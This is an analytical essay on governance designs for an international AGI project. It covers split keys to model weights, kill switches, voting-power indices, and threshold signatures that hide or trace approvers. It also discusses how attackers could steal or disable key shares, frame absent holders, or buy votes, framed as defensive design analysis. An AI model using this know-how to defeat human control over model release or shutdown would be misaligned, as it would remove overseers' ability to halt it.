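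In the first three cases, the full proposal is equivalent to requiring "the US and any five other founders". This holds as long as no more than about 92% of the equity carries votes, because the US and any five other founders then already have two-thirds of the votes. The votes of countries that had bought the whole 23% might therefore never affect a major decision, and the dealer could leave those countries out of the key without changing who can use it.

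Above 92%, the dealer needs both parts of the key. With one share for each eighth of a percentage point, the US would get 416 shares of the voting part, each of the other founders would get 15, and all other countries would get 264 in total. The quota would be 534 of the 800 shares. Each of the nine founders would also get one share of the other part, which requires six of its nine shares. The US would store about 13 kilobytes in total.

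No single set of weights could replace the two parts in general. Suppose two outside countries have 3% of the votes each and a third has 6%. One winning group could be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and the two countries with 3%. Another could be the US, the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the country with 6%. Both have 67.4% of the votes and six founders. If the first group swaps one of its 3% countries for Japan, both groups lose, because the first then has only 66.25% of the votes and the second has only five founders.

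Each stage of the sale could also change the quota, and the dealer would then have to reissue the voting shares. Forethought's companion note *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for fixed voting power, partly because if votes followed population, a country could use AGI to increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and seize power. Fixed votes would also mean the key didn't need to change.

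Drafters could get part of this benefit by requiring two-thirds of all equity, including equity that is unsold or held by companies. The quota would stay at 66.7 percentage points, so the dealer could issue key shares to new buyers without replacing anyone else's, and the US could not reach the quota alone even if companies bought the whole 23%. But each founder could veto major decisions until enough other countries had joined, because the nine founders together hold just 67%.

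### What the draft treaty leaves out

MacAskill presents the appendix as a more detailed version of the proposal, but it requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions and drops the requirement that six founders agree. This is probably an oversight, but it would let the US make every major decision alone before any of the 23% was sold.

The draft's list of major decisions is also longer, adding the choice of laboratory, the transfer of intellectual property to companies, the exclusion of would-be members, and the enforcement and amendment of the treaty. An American government with 67.5% of the votes could therefore amend the treaty without any ally's consent.

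A six-of-nine key would prevent the US government from decrypting a locked model by itself, whatever it did to the treaty. But the draft doesn't mention split weights or kill switches. An ally that signed it as written could not restrain the US with either its vote or a key.

The arrangement would also be temporary, because the draft requires a definitive agreement within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The original Intelsat's definitive agreements reduced the American vote, and the same could happen here. But a new treaty would not change the old key. If the US held a mandatory share, it could refuse to help redistribute the key and so keep its veto over every model locked under the first treaty. The interim treaty should therefore require the holders to transfer existing models to a new key, although a court could not supply the share if the US withheld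 it.

### Who could use the kill switches?

The project's data centres would have kill switches, and Forethought says "leadership from all founding members have access" to them. This could mean any founder can stop the data centres alone, or that the founders have to act together. It is also unclear whether a founder could stop every data centre or only some.

If all nine had to agree, the US could prevent a shutdown by refusing, and the switches would be useless against the American defection MacAskill has in mind. If any founder could stop everything, New Zealand, with less than 2% of the equity, could halt the whole project, and so could a spy who stole its codes. The US could also stop the data centres its allies were relying on.

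A stop rule that matched the major-decision vote would let any group that could have blocked a model's deployment also halt the model. When the vote requires the US and any five other founders, the US can block a decision alone, and any four of the others can block it together. The dealer could encode this by giving the US the whole stop key and splitting the same key among the other eight so that any four can recover it. Four allies could then halt a model over US objections, but no single ally could.

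The order would still need a device to carry it out, and half of the chips would be in data centres in the United States. A government that seized those data centres would first try to disconnect the switches.

MacAskill doubts that the US would accept kill switches. A footnote in the newsletter edition describes a milder alternative, which MacAskill credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy that share at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement. This removes the uncertainty about who may act and needs no split key.

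It also gives the allies much less power. If ownership matched the location of the data centres, the other eight founders would own half the chips, or about 6% each on average. Even if all eight destroyed theirs, the US could keep running the model on the other half. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the US would keep 78% of the chips. A founder that destroyed its chips because of a false alarm could not undo the decision and would lose its own investment.

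Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, mentions a less drastic mechanism, in which a set number of parties could sign an order to disable critical AI hardware remotely. Such a rule would set the number of signatures needed, which MacAskill's text does not, but Bostrom leaves that number and the conditions open. He also points out that governments could, as a last resort, seize data centres on their own territory if the US broke its promises. Under MacAskill's plan, the allies could do the same with their half of the data centres, with or without a kill switch.

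### MacAskill's doubts and the replies

MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress, expects many of its details to be wrong and doesn't intend to develop it further. The plan would split the weights "if technically feasible". MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, but worries that it would be very unusual and make decisions slowly and bureaucratically, and that it could concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would.

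These doubts have grown since the first draft. MacAskill now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software would speed up AI progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI follow human intentions. Both would weaken the case for a single government-led project.

MacAskill also concedes that the founders represent only a small part of the world's population. A commenter on Forethought's LessWrong post called the plan a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes. The commenter argued that China, Europe and others would have no reason to agree, because the US could make most decisions alone and the Five Eyes had the 67% needed for the rest.

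The reader is right about ordinary decisions, but the 67% belongs to all nine founders. If the smaller founders held equal stakes, the Five Eyes would own 59.5%. They are also only five founders, and a major decision requires six. Under the full proposal, they would need at least one of the four chip-supplying countries to pass a major decision, so those four could block it by refusing together. The objection does hold for the nine founders as a group, because they could pass anything even if every other country voted against them.

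Another reader asked what the project could learn from the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put nuclear energy under international control. The reader said it failed because the race it was meant to prevent had already started. A third reader disputed MacAskill's worry about concentrated power, arguing that one private company might pull far ahead of the others. Even if several companies kept pace with each other, this reader argued, their chief executives would probably be more of a clique than the leaders of several nations.

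Bostrom objects to the Intelsat model and proposes that private companies develop AGI instead, with shareholders from all over the world and rules set by governments. His paper appeared before MacAskill's plan and responds to Forethought's earlier work on Intelsat. He expects established property law to hold up better under pressure than a scheme invented for AGI, and thinks treaties might take too long to negotiate if AGI is close. Foreign governments would gain influence mainly by buying voting shares, and would depend on the host country's promise not to seize the company.

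## How much power does a given number of key shares confer?

The US would have 78% of the founders' votes in MacAskill's plan, but a percentage of the votes can be a poor guide to influence. The standard example is the original Council of the European Economic Community, whose six members had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes and needed 12 to pass a decision. Luxembourg had 6% of the votes but no power, because its single vote could change the result only if the other members' votes in favour added up to exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

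*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that this applied only to decisions on a proposal from the European Commission. Other weighted decisions also needed four of the six states in favor. The three large states had 12 votes between them but were one state short, so Luxembourg could complete their majority. If the Council had used split keys, Luxembourg would have needed a share of the key for those decisions.

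### Two ways to count

A voting power index measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome. The Penrose-Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965, treats all combinations of yes and no votes as equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, calculate it for the 1958 Council. For each of the six states, the other five can vote in 32 ways. France's vote decides the outcome in ten of those cases, Belgium's in six, and Luxembourg's in none.

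The normalised version divides each member's count by the total for all members, so the results add up to 100%. France, West Germany and Italy then each have 23.8%, and Belgium and the Netherlands each have 14.3%.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. If members join a coalition one at a time, one of them turns it from losing to winning. A member's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member does this.

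Under the earlier rule "A and (B or C)", A is decisive in three of the four combinations of B's and C's votes, all except the one where both refuse. B is decisive only if A agrees and C refuses, which is one combination in four, and the same goes for C. The normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index is therefore 60% for A and 20% each for B and C.

The Shapley-Shubik index is the share of possible joining orders in which a member completes the coalition. Of the six possible orders, B and C each complete it in one, when they join second after A, and A completes it in the other four. The index is therefore 67% for A and 17% each for B and C. In the example, A had paid 60% of the costs, B 25% and C 15%, but B and C have the same power on both indices.

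### The US and five of eight others

If only the founders vote, a major decision in MacAskill's plan needs the US and any five of the other eight founders. Those eight can vote in 256 ways, and the US decides the outcome in the 93 where at least five of them vote yes. Another founder, such as Japan, is decisive only if the US and exactly four of the remaining seven vote yes, which happens in 35 of the 256 ways the founders other than Japan can vote. The normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index is therefore 24.9% for the US and 9.4% for each other founder.

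For the Shapley-Shubik index, the US completes the coalition if at least five founders have joined before it. The US is equally likely to join in any of nine places, and it completes the coalition in the last four, so its index is 44.4%. The other eight share the remaining 55.6%, or 6.9% each.

The US holds 78% of the votes, but it has only a quarter of the power by one index and less than half by the other, because six founders must also agree. Without that requirement, it would have all the power, since it could reach two-thirds of the votes alone.

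The indices differ partly because they make different assumptions about how many members agree. If each of the eight decides by coin toss, the number of supporters is usually close to four, and the chance of five or more is 36.3%. The Shapley-Shubik index treats every number from zero to eight as equally likely, which raises that chance to 44.4%.

Most of the gap between the two indices comes from how they assign credit. If the US and exactly five others agree, any of the six could block the decision by changing its vote, so the Penrose-Banzhaf count credits all six. Dividing by the total then lowers the US figure from 36.3% to 24.9%. The Shapley-Shubik index credits only one member for each order in which members could join.

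Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Penrose-Banzhaf index measures influence over whether a proposal passes, while the Shapley-Shubik index estimates a member's share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. James Coleman objected in 1971 that most collective decisions have no such prize. Releasing a model affects the states that opposed the release as well as those that agreed to it, so the Penrose-Banzhaf index suits a release key better. If the states that unlocked a model could divide the income from it among themselves, the Shapley-Shubik index would be more relevant.

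The choice of index matters most when one large member faces many small ones. Petróczy gives the example of a voter with 20% of the votes, 200 others who share the rest equally, and a quota of 50%. The large voter has 97.7% of the power on the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index but 24.9% on the Shapley-Shubik index. The Penrose-Banzhaf index treats each vote as a coin toss, so the 200 small voters split almost evenly and the large voter nearly always decides. A study of company shareholders by Dennis Leech found that this index matched independent evidence about large shareholders' power better than the Shapley-Shubik index did. That evidence is more useful for a body like the IMF than for a group of nine founders.

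The indices at least put members in the same order of power if the members can be ranked by a method that Slinko and colleagues describe. One member ranks at least as high as another if it could replace the other in any winning group and the group would still win. This ranking requires no assumptions about how members vote, and it puts the US above the other founders.

In the simplified Security Council, without abstentions, a permanent member is decisive in 848 of the 16,384 possible combinations of the other members' votes, and an elected member in 84. The normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index is therefore 16.7% for each permanent member and 1.7% for each elected member, a ratio of about ten to one. The Shapley-Shubik index is 19.6% and 0.19%, a ratio of more than a hundred to one. The same rule can be expressed with weights of 7 and 1, so the ratio of weights understates a permanent member's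 relative power on both indices.

### What the IMF's figures show

Petróczy calculated the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index for all 191 members of the IMF:

| Member | Power with a 50% quota | Power with an 85% quota | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26% | 2.90% | 16.49% |
| Japan | 5.54% | 2.90% | 6.14% |
| China | 5.49% | 2.90% | 6.08% |
| Italy | 2.78% | 2.81% | 3.02% |
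| Brazil | 2.05% | 2.58% | 2.22% |
| Ethiopia | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.09% |

With a 50% quota, the US has more power than its share of the votes, and the others in the table have slightly less than their shares or about the same. With an 85% quota, the US has the same power index as Japan and China, even though only the US can block a decision alone. This is because when members vote at random, the yes votes almost never reach 85%, and when they do, the margin is usually so small that losing Japan or China would also defeat the decision.

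Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, used older weights and found the same near-equality between the US and Japan, but not on the Shapley-Shubik index. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the other members join a coalition at a steady rate and the US joins at a random moment. The US completes the coalition if the others who have already joined hold at least 68.51% of the votes. The others hold 83.51% in total, so this happens about 18% of the time. The Shapley-Shubik index of the US is therefore about 18%, more than six times its Penrose-Banzhaf index.

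Normalised figures also don't show how hard it is for anyone to act. Felsenthal and Machover compare two rules for three members, a simple majority and unanimity. Each member has a third of the power under both rules, but its vote is decisive half the time under the majority rule and only a quarter of the time under unanimity. Drafters comparing two ways of splitting a key should therefore look at the counts of decisive votes before dividing them by the total.

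### Blocking and initiating

Coleman proposed separate measures for the power to block a decision and the power to bring one about. A member's power to block is the fraction of winning combinations that would lose without it. Its power to initiate is the fraction of losing combinations that would win if it joined. Coleman also defined a body's power to act as the fraction of all combinations that win.

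These measures show what the founders would gain or lose if they replaced MacAskill's six-of-nine key with one that matches the vote:

| | Each founder, any six of nine | The US, US plus five | Each other founder, US plus five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being decisive | 21.9% | 36.3% | 13.7% |
| Normalised Penrose-Banzhaf | 11.1% | 24.9% | 9.4% |
| Shapley-Shubik | 11.1% | 44.4% | 6.9% |
| Power to block | 43.1% | 100% | 37.6% |
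| Power to initiate | 14.7% | 22.2% | 8.4% |

Making the American share mandatory reduces the allies' power to block by only about an eighth, but reduces their power to initiate by more than 40%. It also lowers the group's power to act from 25.4% to 18.2%.

A mandatory share gives its holder complete power to block but may give it little power to initiate. A permanent member of the Security Council can block every resolution, but changing its vote to yes would make only 2.7% of the failing vote combinations pass. The reverse is true of a stop key split by the dual rule. If the US alone, or any four of the other eight founders, can halt a model, the US has 100% power to initiate a halt and 22.2% power to block one.

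*Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech, 2002) applied Coleman's measures to the 1999 vote shares, when the US had 17.55%. With a 50% quota, the US had 76% power to block and 76% power to initiate. Raising the quota to 85% increased its power to block to 100% but reduced its power to initiate to about 0.001%, because only one in 80,000 random combinations of members reached 85%. At that quota, Japan had 99.8% power to block even though it had no veto.

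In 1943, when the Americans wanted major decisions at what became the IMF to require a four-fifths majority so that they would have a veto, John Maynard Keynes warned that the rule would limit the changes the US could make as much as it protected the US from unwanted ones. The IMF raised the requirement from 80% to 85% in 1969 so that the US could contribute less and keep its veto. Kurz and Napel found that under the EU Council's rule for 28 members, about 30 million of the 268 million possible combinations of members could pass a proposal, a power to act of 11.3%. Leech recommends a simple majority for every decision, but drafters may prefer a low power to act for a key to a model's weights, since the model stays locked if the keyholders fail to agree.

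### Choosing weights for a target

Drafters may want to start from the power each member should have and look for a rule that produces it. This is the inverse power index problem, and for small groups an exact answer often doesn't exist. With three members, every monotone rule produces one of four divisions of Penrose-Banzhaf power: 100, 0 and 0%; 50, 50 and 0%; 60, 20 and 20%; or a third each. If drafters wanted 50, 30 and 20%, the closest they could get would be 60, 20 and 20%.

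The nine founders face the same difficulty. To give the US 77.6% of the power, matching its share of the votes, they could require agreement from the US and some number of allies. Requiring two allies gives the US 81.5% of the power on the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index, and requiring three gives it 56.6%. On the Shapley-Shubik index, requiring two gives it 77.8%, almost exactly the target. MacAskill's requirement of five therefore gives the allies much more power than their equity would.

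Larger bodies have more voting rules to choose from. *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees* (2014) cites results showing that, under certain technical conditions, setting members' weights equal to their target shares of power already gives them fairly close to those shares. Leech starts with a guess at the weights, calculates every member's power, raises the weights of members with too little and lowers those of members with too much, then repeats. To give the US 17.55% of the power in the IMF, this procedure assigned it 14.06% of the votes with a 50% quota and 69.78% with an 85% quota.

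Members who have already agreed on their weights can also change the quota. Petróczy found that a quota of 58% or 59% brings IMF members' shares of power closest to their shares of the votes. At 58%, the US has 16.93% of the power and 16.49% of the votes. If the members were splitting a key, the dealer could keep each member's number of shares and change only the degree of the polynomial, though every share would need a new value.

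No efficient method can find exact weights for every target, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* (2018) proves this for both indices. *On the inverse power index problem* (2012) gives an exact method that is practical for small bodies and reports results for up to 16 voters. Its calculations suggest that the hardest Penrose-Banzhaf target gives one member 75% of the power, another 25% and the rest nothing.

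Checking a proposed rule is much easier. Kurz needed less than three seconds to calculate the Penrose-Banzhaf index for all of the IMF's then 188 members, and less than seven minutes for the Shapley-Shubik index. Negotiators could therefore test every draft of a treaty, even if they could not prove that no better draft existed.

### States do not toss coins

Critics of power indices object that real members don't vote independently. At the IMF, for example, an 85% majority would almost never occur if members voted by coin toss, but in December 2023 members with 92.86% of the votes approved an increase in subscriptions.

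Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices are meant to measure only the power that comes from the rule, leaving aside diplomacy, interests and friendships. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which doesn't make people equally successful. They add that nobody can predict which issues will arise over many years or who will side with whom. This is a good reason to use the indices to compare rules, especially for a key that may outlast several governments, but not to treat them as forecasts of how often the members will agree to unlock a model.

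A related objection is that international bodies mostly decide by consensus. The IMF rarely holds a formal vote. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) notes that its Executive Board aims to choose even the Managing Director by consensus, although a majority would be enough. Leech answers that members bargain knowing who would win a vote, so the voting rule still affects the consensus. The objection is weaker still for split keys, because a chair can declare a consensus without counting votes but cannot use the key unless enough members supply their shares.

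Alliances can change the figures much more. If the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand always followed the US, the five would need only one of the other four founders to join them. They would be decisive in 15 of the 16 possible combinations of the other four's votes. On the normalised index, the bloc would have 78.9% of the power and each of the other four would have 5.3%. If the allies voted independently, the US would have 24.9%.

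When allies vote as a bloc, they change the rule for everyone, so adding up their separate indices doesn't give their combined power. The usual method is to treat the bloc as one voter and then work out each member's power within it. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* does this for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which had close economic ties. If they cast their five votes together, with any two of them deciding how, Luxembourg's chance of being decisive would rise from zero to 3 in 16. Belgium and the Netherlands would stay at 3 in 16, while the three large states would each rise from 5 in 16 to 6 in 16.

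*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) also takes groups into account, because the IMF's 25 executive directors often represent several countries. Petróczy describes another model of the Executive Board, in which countries were more likely to join forces with some partners than with others. In that model, the group that included the Netherlands had more power than the US under an 85% quota. Negotiators should therefore calculate the indices for likely alliances as well as for independent votes before agreeing on key shares.

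### How many holders must an attacker compromise?

Power indices also give a rough price for a stolen share. Felsenthal and Machover imagine an outsider who will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails. If the outsider knows nothing about how the members will vote, the most it should pay to control a member's vote is £1 million times the chance that the member is decisive. Under the rule "the US plus five", that is £363,000 for the American vote and £137,000 for any other founder's. A stolen copy of a key share is worth the same, because it lets the thief add that member's yes vote.

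A determined attacker, however, chooses targets deliberately rather than at random. A security engineer would therefore look for the smallest set of holders that could together use the key, because an attacker must compromise at least that many to steal it. The smallest blocking set is the fewest holders whose shares an attacker must destroy to make the key useless.

| Rule | Fewest holders to steal the key | Fewest holders to disable it |
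|---|---|---|
| EEC Council, 1958 weights | 3 of 6 | 2 |
| Any six of nine founders | 6 of 9 | 4 |
| The US and any five other founders | 6 of 9 | 1 |
| Security Council, without abstentions | 9 of 15 | 1 |
| IMF with a 50% quota | 9 of 191 | 9 |

The IMF has far more members than the Security Council, but nine of them hold 50.3% of the votes, so stealing either body's key would take nine successful break-ins. Researchers use a similar count to show how few holders control the votes in some blockchain organisations.

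The count treats all holders as equally hard to attack. If the US guarded its share better than the other founders did, an attacker could avoid it under the six-of-nine rule by choosing the six weakest of the other eight. A mandatory American share would force the attacker to include the US among the six, but the table gives six for both rules. The number of shares per holder matters little. The US would hold 831,407 numbers under the plain version of the IMF's 85% key, but a thief could get them all in one break-in if they were on one computer.

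## Should anyone be able to see which states approved?

If six of nine states unlock a model and it causes harm, the other three will want to know which six. The parliaments of all nine will want to know too, because a minister who can deny approving a release has less reason to refuse one. But a small state that depends on a larger one for aid or chips may approve something it opposes if the larger state can see its vote. A public record also helps vote buyers check that the sellers voted as agreed.

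Secret ballots solve both problems in national elections, where citizens vote on their own behalf. But a delegate represents a country, so secrecy hides the vote from the delegate's own parliament as well as from foreign powers.

Treaty bodies differ on whether to reveal how each state voted. The UN General Assembly's rules of procedure let any member demand a recorded vote, which lists each state's vote, but require secret ballots for elections. Under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, the parties vote in secret if one of them requests it and ten others support the request. The EU's founding treaty requires the Council to vote in public on draft laws.

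The members' choice of key scheme largely determines what observers will learn. That is harder to change later than the voting method in a meeting, where a chair can switch from a show of hands to paper ballots in a few minutes.

### What an approval reveals

A multisignature contains a separate signature from each approving state, so anyone with the member states' public keys can identify the approvers. Boneh and Komlo call such schemes accountable in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*. Their example is a bank transfer that needs approval from three of five executives. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the signature shows which three authorised it.

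An ordinary threshold signature is called private because it reveals nothing about who signed. In the earlier example, members 1 and 3 drew the nonces 8 and 9 and produced the signature (18, 4). Members 1 and 2 could have produced the same signature with the nonces 2 and 4. The public part would be 2² × 2⁴ = 64, or 18 modulo 23. With the same challenge, 4, member 1 would reply 2 + 4 × 2 × 8 = 66, or 0 modulo 11. Member 2, whose share is 0, would reply with its nonce, 4. The replies again add up to 4, so nobody can tell from the signature which pair made it.

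The participants know more than the public about who approved. In FROST, the coordinator receives a reply from each signer and gives every signer a list that shows who else is signing. A small state's approval therefore stays secret only as long as neither the coordinator nor any other signer reveals it.

The coordinator's log would also make a poor official record. Boneh and Komlo point out that a dishonest group could get the coordinator to leave out an entry, or delete it afterwards.

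The voting rule itself can reveal which states approved. If a state's share is mandatory, any valid signature proves that the state consented. Under the rule "the US and any five other founders", a signature proves that the US approved but leaves 56 possible groups of five other founders. Under the Security Council's rule, only the elected members could conceal whether they approved, and under unanimity no state could.

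### Blaming an absent member

Even a complete record of the shares used may identify the wrong states, because under Shamir's scheme a group that can recover a key can also calculate absent members' shares and use them to frame those members.

In its simplest form, threshold decryption lets even outsiders forge a member's partial result. Members 1 and 3 earlier published the partial results 12 and 2. Member 2's share is the average of theirs, so its partial result must be a square root of their product. That product is 24, which is 1 modulo 23, and the relevant square root of 1 is 1. Member 2 would have published the same number, since its share is 0 and 16⁰ = 1, so anyone could claim that member 2 took part. Practical schemes attach a proof to each partial result, and making the proof requires the share itself. This stops outsiders, but two members who pool their shares can still calculate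 another member's share and forge its proof.

Slinko and colleagues proved that every ideal scheme, in which shares are no longer than the secret, has a similar weakness. If a group can use the key but would fail without one of its members, it can calculate the share of any outsider who could replace that member in every successful group. Under a simple quota, any participant could replace any other, so a group that just meets the quota can frame everyone else.

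When members have ranks, juniors may be able to frame seniors. In the earlier example, two seniors held values of the line 5 + 3x, and three juniors held values of the parabola 5 + 3x + 2x². The juniors together can find the parabola, drop its last term and calculate both seniors' shares. The two seniors can find only the line, and they can't calculate the juniors' shares from it. So three junior officials could use the key and leave evidence against their ministers.

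No group can frame a state with a mandatory share, though, because nobody else can calculate that share.

The repair mentioned earlier gives each member a value at a secret, random point on the curve. Suppose member 1's point on the line 5 + 3x is 7 and member 3's is 9, so their shares are the pairs (7, 4) and (9, 10). Members 1 and 3 can combine their shares to find the line, but member 2's point could still be any of the other eight numbers from 1 to 10. With 32-byte numbers, they would have no realistic chance of guessing it.

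Each share now contains two numbers, so the scheme is no longer ideal, but a state can store 64 bytes as easily as 32. More complicated rules can require much larger shares. Slinko and colleagues show that every access structure has a frameproof scheme, but their construction modifies the method of Ito, Saito and Nishizeki, which can require an enormous number of pieces. They leave efficient schemes to future work.

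An investigator also needs something to check a share against. Members 1 and 3 could choose any point on the line, such as (2, 0), and present it as member 2's share. To expose the lie, the dealer could publish a hash of each member's share combined with a random number that only that member receives. The dealer would still know every share and could frame anyone. And once a member has shown its share to others, they can reuse it as false evidence.

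*Extremal Set Theory and LWE Based Access Structure Hiding Verifiable Secret Sharing* (2020) prevents framing differently, by hiding from the holders which groups can use the key. A treaty cannot do this, because its voting rule is public.

If members want a public record, ordinary signatures are simpler. Porechna requires separate checks of who approved and whether enough members approved. After an approval, anyone who has seen the disclosed shares can calculate an absent member's shares for that slot, but they cannot make the absent member look like an approver because they cannot forge its signature.

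### Signatures that only a tracer can open

Boneh and Komlo designed a threshold signature that hides the signers from the public but lets the holder of a tracing key identify them. In its general form, it works as follows:

1. Each approving member signs the message with its own key.
2. A combiner, the party that assembles the final signature, encrypts these signatures so that only the tracing key can open them.
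3. The combiner adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that the encrypted data contains valid signatures from enough members.
4. The combiner signs the whole package, and the verifier checks the proof and the combiner's signature.

Proving a statement about encrypted signatures takes a lot of computation. The more efficient versions use Schnorr signatures and encrypt a list with a 1 for each member that signed and a 0 for each that did not.

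Suppose members 1 and 3 have signed, so the list is 1, 0, 1. Using powers of 2 modulo 23 again, let the tracing key consist of the numbers 2, 3 and 4, one per member. The matching public numbers are 2² = 4, 2³ = 8 and 2⁴ = 16. The combiner draws a random exponent, say 5, and publishes 2⁵ = 32, or 9. It also publishes one number for each member:

- For member 1, 2¹ × 4⁵, which is 1.
- For member 2, 2⁰ × 8⁵, which is 16.
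- For member 3, 2¹ × 16⁵, which is 12.

The tracer raises 9 to the powers 2, 3 and 4, which gives 12, 16 and 6. Dividing the three published numbers by these gives 2, 1 and 2. A 2 means the member signed, and a 1 means it did not. The proof prevents the combiner from encrypting a false list.

With nine members and 32 bytes per number, the simplest efficient version produces a signature of about 1.2 kilobytes. A FROST signature is 64 bytes, but 1.2 kilobytes is still small enough for any device that checks release orders.

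Boneh and Komlo prove that a dishonest group cannot produce a signature that traces to a member who did not sign, even if the group has the combiner's and tracer's keys. This works because each member has its own independent key instead of a point on a shared curve. Their designs can also be extended to require a minimum number of signers from each of several groups, so they could enforce consent by bloc.

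The combiner still learns who signed. If it reveals this, the signers lose their privacy, but nobody becomes able to forge an approval. In *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object to relying on an honest combiner and tracer, and divide the tracing among several parties.

### Who should hold the tracing key?

A state that held the tracing key alone could pressure its allies by checking whether they had voted as promised, which secrecy is meant to prevent. An international secretariat might not be neutral either, because it depends on its host country and largest funders. Boneh and Komlo mention that several parties could share the tracing key, in which case the treaty would need a second access structure for identifying approvers.

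Suppose the nine members share the tracing key themselves, and releasing a model takes six of them. After a harmful release, the six that approved it may refuse to help with an investigation, which leaves three states to do the tracing. The six can therefore conceal their names if tracing takes more than three members. A lower threshold prevents this, but it also lets any three states identify the approvers of every decision, perhaps to punish them. In general, with *n* members and a quota of *k*, tracing can work without the approvers' help only if it takes at most *n* − *k* members.

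Giving shares of the tracing key to outsiders as well as states avoids this choice. The dealer could split the key so that identifying the approvers requires any three states and any three of five judges. The three states that opposed a release could then demand an investigation, but they would have to convince three judges.

The holders should also avoid rebuilding the tracing key, because it opens every approval ever signed. In the efficient designs, they could instead jointly decrypt one list, the same way members unlock a single model.

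The treaty could also postpone disclosure. Boneh and Komlo note that publishing the tracing key makes the scheme fully accountable, and destroying the key makes it fully private. Members could therefore agree to publish the key after 20 years, as many governments do with their archives. Secrecy may not last much longer than that, since a large quantum computer could decrypt the lists of approving states without the key.

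### Hiding who signed a stop order

There is a stronger case for hiding who signed a stop order than who signed a release. A small state that helps stop a model may cost a larger state a lot of money and face retaliation. Members can also restart a model they stopped by mistake, but they cannot recall weights that others have copied.

Under the compromise described earlier, three states could stop a model for 14 days, and each could sign only one stop order per version. A verifier must then detect a second order from the same state, which is difficult if it cannot identify the signers.

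Ring signatures could hide which states approved, because they prove that some member of a group signed without revealing which one. Linkable versions add a tag that exposes repeated signatures by the same member. If the tag depended on the member's key and the version of the model, a state that signed a second order for that version would produce the same tag, so three different tags would prove that three different states wanted to stop the model. This works when votes are equal, but a signature worth 52% of the votes would reveal that the US had signed.

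*PLATRS* (November 2026) combines linking with a way to identify the signer. It is designed for blockchains open only to enrolled organisations and resists attacks by quantum computers. Each member registers a signing key and a separate component that lets others identify that member's signatures. The paper criticises earlier quantum-resistant schemes because some reveal a repeat signer to everyone, while others can link two signatures but never identify the signer.

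Another November design, *LaTSEC* (2026), can be used to identify which participant made a threshold signature fail, but it does not provide a record of who approved a successful one.

### Secret ballots that trustees count

Members can also separate the vote from the key by holding an encrypted ballot and having trustees decrypt only the total. Suppose three members vote with the public key 9 from the earlier example, whose private key is 5. Each encrypts 2 for yes or 1 for no. Members 1 and 3 vote yes, member 2 votes no, and their random exponents are 4, 3 and 2 respectively:

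| Member | Vote | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2⁴ = 16 | 2 × 9⁴ = 12 |
| 2 | No | 2² = 4 | 1 × 9² = 12 |
| 3 | Yes | 2³ = 8 | 2 × 9³ = 9 |

The numbers in the first column multiply to 512, which is 6 modulo 23, and those in the second multiply to 1,296, which is 8. The trustees raise 6 to the power of the private key, 5, which gives 2 modulo 23. They then divide 8 by 2 to get 4, or 2², which shows that two members voted yes without the trustees decrypting any individual ballot.

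However, any group of trustees that can decrypt the total can also decrypt each vote, so the threshold for decryption determines who could break ballot secrecy. Suppose each of the nine states appoints one trustee. With a threshold of six, the six states that won a vote could find out how each of the other three voted. A threshold of seven prevents that, but three states that expected to lose could then block the count by withholding their key shares.

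A high quota also makes the result easier to lose, as happened in the election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research described earlier. In its statement of 21 November, IACR (2025) said that anyone could confirm the cause on the public election page, which showed that two trustees had supplied their part of the decryption and one had not, while the votes themselves stayed secret. The association reopened voting until 20 December with the same electoral roll and candidates, replaced the trustee and promised written instructions for handling keys. Repeating a treaty vote could change its outcome, because states would have another month to put pressure on one another.

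When votes have different weights, even the total can reveal how a state voted. In the original Council of the European Economic Community, for example, a total of 13 would have shown that Luxembourg voted yes, because only Luxembourg had an odd number of votes. To prevent this, the trustees would have to reveal only whether the proposal passed, which takes a more complicated computation than adding up the votes.

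Encryption alone doesn't prevent vote buying either. Member 1 could tell a buyer that its random exponent was 4, and the buyer could recalculate 16 and 12 to confirm a yes vote. Some voting systems send each ballot through a server that changes its random part, so the voter can't prove how it voted.

With a split key, a state could sell its share instead of its vote. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer who advertises for shares of a secret and offers payment and immunity to holders who submit them. Traceable secret sharing is meant to deter such sales by making the sellers identifiable. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) considers holders who have too few shares to recover the secret, but who build them into a device that reveals it once the buyer adds enough others. Farràs and Guiot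 (2025) presented the first scheme that can trace such a device under general access structures, not just quotas. An investigator can identify at least one seller by testing how the device responds to different inputs, without opening it.

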